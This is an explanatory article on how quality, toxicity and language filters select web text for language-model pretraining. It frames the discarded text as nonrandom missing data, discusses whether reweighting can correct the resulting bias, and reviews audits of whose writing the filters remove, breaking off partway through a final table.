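# Pretraining filters as nonrandom missing data, and whether reweighting can correct the bias

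## How does a classifier decide which web pages a model is trained on?

A large language model is a neural network that writes by predicting text one piece at a time. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of building one, developers fit the network to trillions of words of text, much of it from the public web. Programs score the web pages beforehand, and most pages never reach the model. Because these filters exclude text based on its content, they can cause a problem that statisticians call nonrandom missing data. Statisticians have several remedies for it, but whether any of them could work on training text depends first on how the filters operate.

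Language models train on tokens, which are words or parts of words. At every position in a document, the network assigns a probability to each token that might come next, and training adjusts the network to raise the probability of the token that does. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct token, averaged over all positions. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Researchers also compute the loss on text outside the training data to gauge how well a model has learned that kind of writing. The objective has no term for truth or balance, so a model becomes good at predicting whatever mixture of text it trains on.

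Many developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web snapshots that has been running since 2007, because running a web crawler at scale is expensive (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024, *The FineWeb Datasets*). Its August 2026 snapshot contains 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts (Common Crawl, 2026, *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*). The crawled text before filtering is the pool, and the small fraction that survives, on which the model trains, is the filtered corpus. When Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, ran standard filters over a sample of Common Crawl, 28.2% of the text passed the English-language filter alone, 13% passed the full set of rule-based filters, and 2.1% remained after deduplication and a quality classifier.

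The rule-based filters use crude criteria to drop pages that are in the wrong language, are full of repetition or do not look like prose. Penedo and colleagues, for instance, discard any document in which 12% or fewer of the lines end in punctuation. The quality classifier makes finer distinctions, selecting which of the remaining readable pages are worth training on.

### From a reference set to a cutoff

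*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard recipe. Developers start with a reference set, a small collection of documents they regard as good, such as encyclopedia articles, books or model answers to questions. An embedding model turns each document into a vector, a list of numbers (384 in the paper's experiments) that places texts with similar content near one another. The developers then draw equal numbers of documents from the reference set and the pool of web pages, label the first group positive and the second negative, and fit a binary classifier (a logistic regression in the paper) to separate the two.

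Nobody checks that the negative examples are bad. In *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection*, Messmer, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) extend the method to 20 languages and explicitly assume that most random web documents are not well structured or rich in knowledge, so a random sample can serve as the negatives.

The classifier then gives every document in the pool a score between 0 and 1. The developers pick a fraction k, use a sample to estimate the score that separates the top k of the pool from the rest, and keep every document at or above that score. The threshold is hard, so if k is 10%, a page just outside the top tenth is excluded entirely, while one just inside it is kept in full. One of Messmer and colleagues' classifiers uses only the first 512 tokens, so the opening of a long document determines whether the rest is included.

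A little algebra shows what the score measures. Write p_ref(x) for the probability of a document x under the distribution behind the reference set, and p_pool(x) for its probability under the pool. With equal numbers of examples from each, Bayes' rule gives the chance that x came from the reference set:

s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_pool(x)) = r(x) / (1 + r(x)), where r(x) = p_ref(x) / p_pool(x).

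An ideal classifier outputs this number, which rises with the density ratio r(x). A ratio of 1 gives a score of 0.5, and a ratio of 9 gives 0.9. Training on unequal numbers of positives and negatives would multiply the ratio by a constant, which changes the scores but not their order. Keeping the top k of the pool therefore means keeping every document with r(x) at or above some cutoff τ.

Ranking by a ratio favours documents that are likely under the reference set and unlikely under the pool, as Nait Saada and colleagues point out. Suppose that news reports make up 10% of both the reference set and the pool, while step-by-step explanations make up 1% of the reference set and 0.1% of the pool. News is ten times as common as the explanations in the reference set, but its ratio is 1 and theirs is 10. The explanations are therefore selected first, and a strict cutoff may exclude the news entirely.

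### GPT-3, DCLM and FineWeb-Edu

OpenAI filtered web pages for GPT-3 with a quality classifier but set no hard threshold. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) describes the classifier as a logistic regression on word-count features. It was trained to distinguish raw Common Crawl pages from positive examples drawn from Wikipedia, a collection of books, and WebText, a set of pages linked in Reddit posts with at least three karma. For each document, the program drew a random number from a Pareto distribution with parameter 9 and kept the document if the number exceeded 1 − s, where s was the classifier's score.

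The function returns a value above t with probability (1 + t)^−9. A document with score s is kept if that value is above 1 − s, so its chance of surviving the filter is (2 − s)^−9. A document with a score of 1 always survived. At 0.9 the chance was 42%, at 0.5 it was 2.6%, and at 0 it was about 0.2%. The stated purpose was to take mostly high-scoring pages but "still include some documents that were out of distribution". Filtering cut 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes, but no score ruled a page out completely.

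Later public datasets switched to hard thresholds. DataComp-LM (DCLM) is a testbed in which researchers compete to choose the best training set from a common pool of 240 trillion tokens. For their own entry, described in *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) chose fastText, a fast, simple classifier based on words and word pairs. They trained it on about 400,000 documents, half positive examples and half negative. The positive examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic collection of instructions and answers for training chat assistants, and from high-scoring posts on the Reddit forum ExplainLikeImFive. The negative examples were a random sample of web text that had already passed rule-based filters. The filter keeps the highest-scoring 10% of documents.

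These choices were based on benchmark results. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 41.0 over 22 tasks with this reference set, 37.5 with a mixture like GPT-3's, and 35.7 with Wikipedia alone. Loosening the cutoff to 15% and then 20% lowered the average to 39.8 and then 38.7. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) defines this narrow sense of "quality" as "a classifier's predicted usefulness for pretraining", which is itself a stand-in for benchmark performance.

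Such a classifier can reject plenty of decent writing. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) reports an attempt to rebuild the DCLM classifier and inspect its outliers. Many of the pages that scored zero were well-formed and informative. The classifier had probably learned to treat news articles, and other prose not in question-and-answer form, as low quality. This would be consistent with the density ratio, since news is common on the web and rare among chatbot answers.

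FineWeb-Edu's classifier was trained on a language model's ratings instead of a reference set. Penedo and colleagues had Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct rate 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, with a prompt that stressed grade-school and middle-school knowledge so that technical abstracts would not get all the high scores. Running a model of that size on the whole pool would take too much compute, so they fitted a linear regression, on top of a small embedding model, to 410,000 of the ratings and used it to score all 15 trillion tokens of their FineWeb corpus. They kept documents whose rounded score was 3 or more, which totalled 1.3 trillion tokens. On the 50,000 ratings held back for testing, the regression reproduced Llama's ratings at that cutoff with an F1 score (a measure that penalises both wrongly kept and wrongly dropped pages) of 82%.

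This classifier predicts a rating rather than a document's origin, so its score is not a density ratio. It still applies a hard threshold, and its scores still depend on form. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in Wikipedia's style while instructing it to preserve the information. The mean FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and roughly 6% of the pages crossed the cutoff only after rewriting. The ratings themselves may be part of the problem. On 100 pages, human raters using the same criteria gave scores that were on average 0.77 points lower than a Llama model's. The researchers chose those pages for their large jumps in score, so the gap on ordinary pages could well be smaller.

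Some recent pipelines replace the single cutoff with a sliding scale. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), following *Olmo 3* (2025), describes a curve that sets how often the model sees text from each of twenty quality tiers. The classifier then has to rank documents reliably across the whole range. If the curve sets a tier's rate to zero, the text in that tier is still excluded entirely.

### Toxicity filters and word lists

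Quality classifiers often run alongside other filters, such as toxicity filters, which remove offensive text. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023) defines such text as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language "likely to make someone leave a discussion". The simplest toxicity filter is a word list. C4, an early public web corpus, excluded any page containing an entry from a list of "bad words". *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) points out that such lists ignore context, although many listed words have inoffensive uses and even a slur can be acceptable in some contexts. Other lists apply to web addresses and remove little; in *Olmo 3*'s pipeline, this step removed roughly 1% of the pool. Developers also use toxicity classifiers, which are often proprietary, so outsiders cannot inspect how they work.

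A toxicity filter keeps a page unless something in it resembles the forbidden material, whereas a quality classifier with a strict cutoff drops a page unless it resembles the approved material. The quality classifier can therefore exclude whole kinds of writing that nobody objected to. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports experiments in which toxicity filtering of C4 lowered performance on most kinds of question answering, while the effects of quality filtering were hard to predict from the measured characteristics of the data.

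### Does the filter find text like the reference set?

The usual justification for a quality classifier is that developers would train on the reference set itself if it were bigger, and that the filter finds more of the same. Nait Saada and colleagues tested this and found it mostly wrong. They trained models with 350 million parameters on the top-scoring pages of RedPajama-V2, a web corpus of 32 trillion tokens, using several reference sets and many cutoffs. They then measured accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, and loss on the reference set.

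Accuracy generally rose as the filter tightened, though it dipped at the strictest settings when the reference set was a specialised mathematics corpus. Loss on the reference set fell at first and then rose again for every reference set except ARC-Easy itself, where accuracy and loss improved together. With OpenOrca (instructions and answers) and KnowledgePile (knowledge-rich web text), the strictest filters produced models that predicted the reference set worse than a model trained on the unfiltered pool.

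The density ratio explains the pattern. Some documents in any reference set look much like ordinary web text. Their ratio is low, so the filter removes similar text from the training data. To check this, the researchers divided KnowledgePile into ten groups by classifier score. As k shrank, loss on the top-scoring group fell steadily while loss on the bottom-scoring group rose sharply, and the average across the ten groups followed the U-shape. The filter thus discards part of the reference set's distribution along with most of the pool's. This happens to improve benchmark results because the high-scoring part of the reference set is closer to the benchmark questions.

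Importance sampling uses the same ratio, r(x), as a sampling weight. Since p_pool(x) multiplied by r(x) equals p_ref(x), drawing pool documents in proportion to r(x) reproduces the reference distribution. A hard threshold instead gives documents a weight of 1 if their ratio is above the cutoff and 0 if it is below, which yields a truncated copy of the pool.

For a practical version of importance sampling, Nait Saada and colleagues used CRISP, a method from *Task-Adaptive Pretrained Language Models via Clustered Importance Sampling* (Grangier, Fan and colleagues, 2024). CRISP sorts the pool into clusters by embedding and counts how often each cluster occurs in the reference set. It then samples clusters at those frequencies and draws a random pool document from each sampled cluster. Each cluster c in effect gets the weight w(c) = P(c | reference set) / P(c | pool). The method assumes that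 reference and pool documents within a cluster are alike.

CRISP produced models that predicted the reference set well, but matching a distribution is a different aim from raising a benchmark score, and the usual filter serves the second aim. With OpenOrca as the reference set, the hard threshold gave better benchmark accuracy than CRISP. With ARC-Easy, CRISP's closer match to the reference set also improved benchmark accuracy. This is consistent with the results of Grangier and colleagues, whose method beat a thresholded classifier in tests where the reference set represented the target task.

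A further experiment tested whether filtering still helps when high-quality data are plentiful. The researchers used OpenOrca to select the top 20% of the pool, trained a second classifier on this expanded reference set, and kept the top 1%. A model trained on the refiltered text reached 53.8% accuracy, against 50.1% for one trained directly on the expanded set under the same conditions. They conclude that filtering can beat training on high-quality data even when there is plenty of it. The result supports a narrower claim, because the expanded set was a fifth of a web crawl and not a curated collection, so the experiment also compares a strict filter with a loose one.

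Nait Saada and colleagues found that training on text with middling scores from the OpenOrca classifier worked better than training on either the bottom 30% or the top 5%, which they suggest may be because the middle bands are more diverse. If the score tracked a single scale of quality, one might expect training on higher-scoring text to help with lower-scoring text as well. The researchers saw something close to this when they degraded documents by shuffling their tokens. Models trained on cleaner text usually predicted even the shuffled text better.

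One classifier accidentally learned to treat shortness as a sign of quality because the documents in its reference set, OpenOrca, are shorter than typical web pages. Changing the mix of lengths on the OpenOrca side did not remove the bias. It went away only when negative examples were also selected to match the shorter lengths. The bias never appeared with KnowledgePile as the reference set. It was caught partly because length is easy to measure. The same mechanism would work on a dialect or a political viewpoint that was rarer in the reference set than in the pool.

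## Is the discarded text missing at random?

The harm done by missing data depends largely on why the data are missing. If a flood destroys half of a survey's forms, the remaining forms can still describe everyone who answered, but they cannot if the lost forms came from everyone with a complaint. *Inference and Missing Data* (Rubin, 1976) set out the conditions under which an analyst can ignore the process that caused the gaps, and the three categories of missing data that statisticians now use grew out of that paper.

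Suppose an analyst wants to know the viewpoint v of each page in the pool, meaning the stance it takes on some disputed question. The analyst can observe v only for pages that survived the filter, but has a record m of other properties, such as the web address, for every page. The categories differ in what a page's chance of survival depends on. Mai, Du and colleagues (2023), in *A Robust Classifier under Missing-Not-At-Random Sample Selection Bias*, write the last two in this form, and the first fits the same pattern:

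- Missing completely at random (MCAR): P(kept | m, v) = P(kept)
- Missing at random (MAR): P(kept | m, v) = P(kept | m)
- Missing not at random (MNAR): P(kept | m, v) ≠ P(kept | m)

If a developer keeps a random one in ten pages from a crawl, the discarded pages are missing completely at random (MCAR). The corpus shrinks, but the proportion of each kind of text stays the same, apart from chance variation.

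A rule that drops every page from a list of web domains makes the dropped text missing at random (MAR), because a page's address alone determines whether it is dropped. The name is misleading, since the removals can be very lopsided. If the list consists of partisan sites, most of the dropped pages may lean one way, but the text is still MAR.

A quality classifier can give different scores to two pages from the same site on the same day because of how they are written. If the wording that affects the score correlates with viewpoint, then whether the filter keeps a page depends on viewpoint even among pages with identical records, and the text is missing not at random (MNAR).

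Rubin's paper does not use the term MCAR. *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?* (Seaman, Galati and colleagues, 2013) explains that Rubin paired MAR with a second condition, that the observed data be "observed at random", and that the two together amount to what statisticians now call MCAR. Rubin showed that MAR is enough for analyses that maximise a likelihood, provided that the parameters of the missingness process are distinct from those of the data. Language-model training also maximises a likelihood, but Rubin's guarantee does not cover it, because the guarantee applies to an analysis that uses everything on record, including the addresses of rejected pages, and training uses nothing from those pages.

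### Three observers

The same missing data can fall into different categories for different analysts, because the categories are defined relative to what the analyst has on record. *On Prediction Feature Assignment in the Heckman Selection Model* (Mai and Wu, 2023) defines selection as MNAR if it still depends on the outcome given the particular features the analyst uses for prediction.

For the developer who runs the filter, nothing is missing. The developer has the text of every rejected page, knows its score and the cutoff, and can label a sample of the rejects to find out how opinion divides on a question. Seaman and colleagues point out that fully observed data are always MAR under Rubin's own definition. The statisticians Heitjan and Diggle disagreed in print about such a case. Heitjan described a variable that could have been missing for some people but was recorded for everyone, and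 called the data MAR. Diggle objected that the chance of recording the variable still depended on its value. Heitjan was applying the definition to the dataset in hand, and Diggle to every dataset the process might have produced. A developer who has the whole pool on disk can use Heitjan's version.

For an outsider who has only the filtered corpus and some metadata for the rest of the crawl, the discarded text is missing not at random (MNAR), since addresses and dates do not reveal how a page is written. A record of whatever drives the selection would help. In *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias*, Zadrozny (2004) argues that when selection depends on both the features and the label, the relation between them cannot be learned from the selected sample alone. It can be learned if the analyst also has variables that fully control the selection, recorded for the rejected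 examples as well.

The classifier's score is such a variable. If a developer published the score of every page in the pool, the outsider's problem would change from MNAR to MAR, even if the developer restored none of the discarded pages. Common Crawl is public, so an outsider with enough computing power could recreate the scores if the developers have also released the classifier.

Much of the literature on missing data concerns records that lack some values. In Mai and colleagues' example, a university knows every student's school grades and test scores but lacks a later measure of achievement for those who have not declared a major. A rejected web page leaves no such partial record in the training data. Zadrozny's setting is closer to pretraining filtering because whole examples are missing. The training loss is the same whether a view is rare on the web or rare only because of the filter.

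### What a model learns from the kept pages

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) describes pretraining as density estimation, in which the model approximates the probability distribution of its training text. A perfect model would match that distribution exactly, although this would take a prohibitive amount of data. Ideally, then, a model trained on a filtered corpus would match the distribution of the filtered corpus, which follows from a short calculation.

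Split a document into a prefix c and a continuation y. Let p(y | c) be the probability of the continuation in the pool, and let π(c, y) be the retention probability of documents that begin with c and go on with y. Bayes' rule gives

p(y | c, kept) = p(y | c) π(c, y) / Σ p(y′ | c) π(c, y′),

where the sum runs over all possible continuations y′. The denominator is the average retention probability of documents that begin with c. A hard threshold keeps or drops each complete document with certainty, but many documents can share a prefix and the next few words. For them, π(c, y) is the share that score above the cutoff, so a filter with no randomness in it can still have a retention probability of 30%.

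If π depends on c alone, the same factor appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. The filter then changes the mix of topics and how often each prefix appears in the training data, but not what tends to follow it. If π also varies with y, it does not cancel, and the continuations that the filter is more likely to keep gain probability at the expense of the others.

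*Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) derives a similar rule for models retrained on selected samples of their own output. Under this rule, selecting samples by preference multiplies each text's probability by a weight, and a model fitted without constraints matches the reweighted distribution exactly.

How much text the classifier scores also matters. Messmer and colleagues' classifier scores only the first 512 tokens of a page, so any longer prefix contains everything that affected the score. The filter can therefore distort what the model learns about the opening, but not about the rest of the page.

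Zadrozny tested cases where selection depends on the input alone. In one experiment, logistic regression recovered practically the same curve from a selected sample as from the full 1,000 artificial points, even though the chance of selection rose with the input variable. In another, people under 30 were nine times as likely as older people to enter the training set, and the resulting loss of accuracy shrank as the training set grew. Zadrozny shows that this holds for any method that, like next-token prediction, directly models the probability of a label given the input, as long as every kind of input has some chance of selection.

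The reassurance applies only with unlimited data. When a filter makes a topic rare, the model's estimates for it are noisier, and a model with limited capacity may fit common topics better by fitting rare ones worse.

Filtering is harmful when it keeps pages on one side of a question at a higher rate than pages on the other. Suppose 1,000 pages discuss a proposal, 600 in favour and 400 against, and the filter keeps 30% of the pages in favour and 10% of those against. The corpus then holds 180 pages in favour and 40 against, so the share in favour rises from 60% to 82%. Keeping 22% of each group would have produced a corpus of the same size, with 132 pages in favour and 88 against, and the share would have stayed at 60%.

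The odds of support in the pool are 600 to 400, or 1.5. The filter retains supporting pages at three times the rate of the others, so the odds in the corpus are 4.5, a share of 82%. *How to be fair?* (2024) proves that, in general, selection multiplies the odds of a label by the ratio of the retention rates, provided that retention depends only on the label and group membership. The filter's overall strictness doesn't affect the share, so retention rates of 3% and 1% would also give 82%, from a tenth as many pages.

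An outsider who counts 180 pages in favour and 40 against in the filtered corpus cannot infer how opinion was divided in the original pool. A pool of 818 pages in favour and 182 against would have produced the same counts if the filter had kept 22% of each. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt et al., 2026) calls a quantity identifiable if the data, together with explicit assumptions, determine it uniquely. By that definition, the division of opinion in the pool is not identifiable from the filtered corpus alone.

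A bigger crawl would not correct the bias. Spirtes, Meek and Richardson (2013), in *Causal Inference in the Presence of Latent Variables and Selection Bias*, distinguish chance variation, which larger samples tend to reduce, from selection bias, which they do not reduce. With 220 kept pages, the estimate of 82% has a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points. With 220,000, the standard error is less than 0.1 points, but the estimate is still 22 points too high.

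Models can also make such errors with high confidence. Howe (2026), in *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty*, trained neural networks on simulated data in which the chance of selection depended partly on a hidden variable correlated with the noise in the outcome. Intervals built from five networks at a time should have contained the outcome 90% of the time, but with a correlation of 0.9 they contained it only 64.4% of the time in the regions where selection was least likely. All five networks had converged on the same wrong curve, so comparing them did not reveal the error. The intervals worked properly when there was no correlation, so sparse data did not cause the failure. These networks predicted numbers rather than text, so the experiment supports the mechanism but gives little evidence of how large the effect would be in a language model.

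The formula gives the distribution a model would learn under perfect optimisation, but real training only approximates this ideal. If optimisation were perfect, no model could predict shuffled text better than one trained on shuffled text, yet Nait Saada and colleagues observed a model that did.

### How a filter can shift opinion without detecting it

A classifier can produce the 82% without representing viewpoint at all. Suppose that the 1,000 pages are either explanatory articles or comment threads, and that supporters of the proposal write more of the articles. Articles make up 450 of the 600 pages in favour but only 100 of the 400 against. A filter that keeps 40% of articles and no comment threads will retain 180 pages in favour and 40 against, as before, although it treats the two sides identically within each format. Tone or dialect could have the same effect.

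The model's error in this example depends on the prompt. Among articles, 82% are in favour both before and after filtering, so the model learns the correct proportion for a prefix that is clearly the start of an article. A bare question does not indicate a format, so the relevant proportion is the 60% in favour across the whole pool, but the model learns 82%. For a prefix that looks like a comment thread, the proportion in the pool is 33%, but the filtered corpus contains no threads from which to learn it. Weighting each kept page by the inverse of its retention probability could restore the balance between formats if a few threads had survived, but here none did. These errors are relative to the pool, which is itself not a census of public opinion.

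Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz's rewriting experiment showed that real filters respond to style. Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that what these classifiers measure as quality is close to similarity of style or subject. Even when they used benchmark questions as the reference set, the highest-scoring web pages were not always those with embeddings closest to the benchmark. Frauen and colleagues list the disproportionate removal of dialect by toxicity filters among the selection biases of pretraining.

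In the example, recording the format of all 1,000 pages would make the missing text MAR, but recording only their topic would not. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) grouped web pages into 24 clusters by their embeddings and compared the clusters with separate labels for topic and format. On a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical), the clusters scored 0.46 against topic and only 0.13 against format. Adjusting for these clusters would account for much of a page's topic but little of its format.

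Filtering can create associations that the pool does not have. Spirtes and colleagues describe the general case, in which two unrelated properties become related in a sample because both influence selection. For example, a pool might contain 400 pages, with 100 for each combination of tone (formal or informal) and format (question-and-answer or other). A filter that accepts pages with a formal tone or a question-and-answer format would drop only the 100 informal pages in other formats. In the pool, half the pages of each format are formal. After filtering, half the question-and-answer pages are still formal, but now all the pages in other formats are formal. A model trained on the filtered corpus would learn this association as if it reflected how people write.

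### Shifts between topics and within them

If filters only rebalanced broad topics and formats, the mix of opinions within each would stay the same. Wettig and colleagues measured how much of the effect of two well-known filters comes from this rebalancing. They used small classifiers to assign each page in 200 billion tokens of cleaned Common Crawl text one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats, giving 576 combinations. For each filter, they calculated what share of the selected text came from each combination. They then built a second corpus with the same shares but chose the pages within each combination at random.

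Models with 1 billion parameters were trained on 29 billion tokens from each corpus. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a lower perplexity means the model predicts held-out text better.

| Training text | Average accuracy on nine tasks (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Base corpus, no quality classifier | 51.6 | 12.1 |
| FineWeb-Edu filter | 54.2 | 14.7 |
| FineWeb-Edu's topic and format mix, random pages | 53.8 | 12.9 |
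| DCLM filter | 55.1 | 14.0 |
| DCLM's topic and format mix, random pages | 52.8 | 12.5 |

Rebalancing topics and formats alone reproduced 84% of FineWeb-Edu's gain in accuracy but only 35% of DCLM's. It accounts for less of the increase in loss, calculated from the perplexities: about a third for FineWeb-Edu and less than a quarter for DCLM. Even FineWeb-Edu therefore seems to do more than change the mix. Wettig and colleagues conclude that choosing individual documents alters the training distribution far more than rebalancing does. Much of the change therefore takes place within the 576 combinations of topic and format, where retention can vary with a page's content.

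Part of that change is probably a finer shift of subject rather than viewpoint, since a topic as broad as politics covers thousands of separate questions. Wettig and colleagues suggest that the filters may also respond to misspellings and factual errors. The researchers' labels do not capture these errors or the stance of a text. Both filters increase the share of text about politics, the topic where a shift of opinion would matter most.

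## Whose text do the filters remove?

Filters do not record who wrote a page or whom it describes, so researchers have to label a sample of pages themselves to find out whose text a filter removes. They then run the filter, or a copy of it, on the sample and compare how often it keeps each group's pages.

Some audits label the author of a text and others label the people it mentions, so their results can differ without contradicting each other. Suppose a filter removes three pages about transgender people: a memoir by a transgender woman, a report by a journalist who is not transgender, and a politician's argument against letting people change their legal sex. Only the memoir has a transgender author, and she may well reject the politician's position. A count of mentions would be the same if the filter had removed three such memoirs.

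### Where authors live and what they do

A replica of the classifier that OpenAI used for GPT-3 gave modestly higher scores to writing from richer and more urban places. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) built the replica from the classifier's published description and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high-school newspapers. These newspapers are the same kind of publication but come from different communities, which the researchers compared using census figures for each school's ZIP code or county.

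They then fitted a regression to the average scores of 968 schools. A rise of about one percentage point in the average score was associated with 14 points more of the county's population living in urban areas, 17 points more adults with a degree, a doubling of home values, or a quadrupling of the school's size. The model explained only 14% of the variation between schools. Public schools scored 1.5 points higher than private ones, which does not fit a simple preference for privilege.

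Small effects can add up. For example, the coefficients predict a gap of about 11 points between the scores of a school in a county that is 80% rural and a school with four times as many students in a wholly urban county, where the share of graduates is 40 points higher and homes cost four times as much. GPT-3's sampling rule was about 1.8 times as likely to keep a page scoring 0.36 as one scoring 0.25.

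What a text was about mattered more to its score than where it was written. Among 10,000 opinion pieces from the same newspapers, those about Donald Trump and presidential elections scored 35 points higher than those about food. A rise of that size from 0.25 makes a page more than seven times as likely to survive the filter. In essays from an English-language exam, the question predicted the filter's score far better than the examiners' grade did. Essays on whether advertisements exaggerate averaged 0.74, while essays on whether to travel in a guided group averaged 0.05. The regression on schools does not control for what their students wrote about, so some of the gap between places may come from differences in subject.

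Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, extended this kind of test to 10.3 million websites. Each site had an "about" page, where the owners describe themselves, and the researchers used that page to label the site's subject, its country, and whether it belonged to an individual or an organisation. For individuals, they also extracted occupations and other roles. They then ran ten filters on a different page from each site. Five score a page by its resemblance to a reference set, one (Gopher) applies simple rules about length and repetition, and four detect English. For the filters that give scores, the researchers simulated a strict version that keeps only the top 10% of pages and a lenient one that removes only the bottom 10%.

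Individuals' pages survived filtering more often than organisations' pages, which was unexpected because organisations can afford editors. The strict version of the GPT-3 classifier kept 15% of individuals' pages and 8% of organisations' pages, which raised individuals' share from 25% of the sample to 37% of the pages kept. Gopher's rules removed 25.9% of individuals' pages and 28.3% of organisations'. This is partly because organisations run most of the online shops and product catalogues, which score badly. But individuals also scored higher within most subjects, for every score-based filter except one that used pages cited by Wikipedia as its reference set. Organisations' pages tended to be shorter and more repetitive.

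Which individuals' pages scored highest depended on the filter's reference set. A classifier trained to recognise pages linked from Reddit put 43% of game developers' pages in its top tenth and 31% of home inspectors' pages in its bottom tenth. One trained on Wikipedia gave top scores to a third of sopranos' pages. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations tended to score lower with all five reference-set filters, but the relationship was small. Higher pay was associated with less filtering for only two of the six quality filters.

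An average can also hide a split within a group. One of the 50 subject clusters consists largely of personal blogs. The GPT-3 classifier put 16% of its pages in the top tenth and another 16% in the bottom tenth. Keeping only the top tenth of all pages would therefore increase the cluster's share of the corpus, while removing only the bottom tenth would reduce it.

Geography mattered most for the language detectors. One of them, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. The gap for Asia remained after Lucy and colleagues controlled for subject and length. They also read the passages that the detectors had marked as foreign. Some were English but full of unfamiliar names of people, places and products. Others were on pages that did mix languages, often because they included a translation of the same content.

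A country's wealth, however, did not predict its scores. Three of the filters showed a weak correlation with gross domestic product, but no correlation was statistically significant without China, which has a very large economy and was often the most heavily filtered country.

### Filters that look for educational value

The audits of 2022 and 2024 mostly tested older classifiers. *QuRating* (Wettig, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) introduced a filter of the same name that is more like FineWeb-Edu's, and tested it on the AboutMe websites. The researchers had GPT-3.5 compare pairs of texts on four criteria: writing style, facts and trivia, educational value, and the expertise needed to understand the text. They trained a smaller model on these comparisons to score texts. They then sampled a tenth of the websites' pages, with a probability that rose exponentially with the score, so groups with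 a retention rate above 10% gained share of the data and groups below 10% lost it.

Sampling by educational value kept 16% of pages from the cluster on universities and research and 6% of those on women's fashion. Sampling by required expertise kept 22% of pages by postdoctoral fellows but only 6% by people who described themselves as "mommy", and only slightly more by quilters and florists. The researchers noted that this criterion and the one for facts and trivia disfavored several roles conventionally associated with women. Differences between regions were much smaller. Sampling by educational value kept about 8% to 10% of pages from every region.

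These skews came from sampling that gave even low-scoring pages a chance of being kept. When Wettig and colleagues instead kept only the highest-scoring pages, the gaps grew far wider in every category. FineWeb-Edu also uses a hard threshold. Its prompt and rating model are different, so the QuRating figures do not carry over directly, but FineWeb-Edu probably also treats postdoctoral fellows and quilters differently.

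### African American Language

The corpora filtered with FineWeb-Edu's and DCLM's classifiers contain very little African American Language, the rule-governed variety of English that many African Americans speak. Its features include leaving out "is" ("he running") and using "be" for habitual actions. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 public corpora for African American Language, using a dialect classifier that other researchers had developed on Twitter posts.

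The classifier assigned 0.18% of documents in RedPajama-v2, a lightly filtered corpus, to African American Language. The share was 0.03% in FineWeb, 0.01% in DCLM's filtered corpus and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu. FineWeb-Edu is the part of FineWeb that its own classifier keeps, so that filter seems to have cut the share about thirtyfold. The researchers did not measure DCLM's pool before filtering, so the same comparison can't be made there.

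C4 also comes in a version without its list of "bad words". Deas and colleagues counted 447,032 documents in the dialect in that version and 280,604 in the standard one, so the list removed 37% of these documents, compared with about 8% of all documents. Omitting "is" was the dialect's most common feature before the list was applied, but it was much less prominent in the documents that remained.

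The dialect classifier makes many mistakes, though. Three native speakers trained in linguistics read 1,054 of the C4 texts it picked out. They found features of the dialect in 44.7% of the texts it gave a probability of 50% to 60%, but in only 23% of those it gave the highest probabilities. Many of the false matches were lists of search terms and rappers' names. A quality filter would probably drop such lists whoever wrote them, so spam removal may account for some of the thirtyfold fall in FineWeb-Edu.

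Even genuine features of the dialect do not reliably show who wrote a text. The annotators judged 51% of the standard C4 texts with such features unlikely to be by a native speaker. Most of these looked machine-generated, and others came from companies imitating the dialect on social media. The count also misses African American authors who write in standard English.

A second experiment, by Deas and colleagues, tested 16 language, toxicity and quality filters directly on equal numbers of RedPajama-v2 texts in African American Language and in White Mainstream English, their term for the variety associated with white Americans. Thirteen filters gave the African American Language texts lower scores on average. Two of the three exceptions had Wikipedia among their reference texts, although one might expect an encyclopedia to produce the opposite result.

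The African American texts were about a third shorter, which could account for part of the gap, since longer articles scored higher in the school-newspaper study. Scores also varied by type of text, with 11 of the 16 filters scoring transcripts of African American speech higher than song lyrics or tweets. Such transcripts are rare online, and the researchers suggest that the choice of sources may have more effect than the filters on how much of the dialect reaches a corpus.

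### People mentioned in the text

Counting mentions of people gives a different result, in which the direction of the bias depends on the kind of filter. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) took five samples of about 100,000 English pages each from an August 2024 crawl. They matched people's names in the pages to entries in Wikidata, a public database, to find each person's gender and origin. Their "post-colonial" category includes minorities within Western countries, such as African Americans. They then applied seven filters and recorded the percentage of mentions each removed.

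| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3 | 4.2 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| HateBase list of slurs | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Perspective API (toxicity) | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| profanity-check | 0.21 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| Quality classifier, Wikipedia as reference set | 15.1 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 11.2 |
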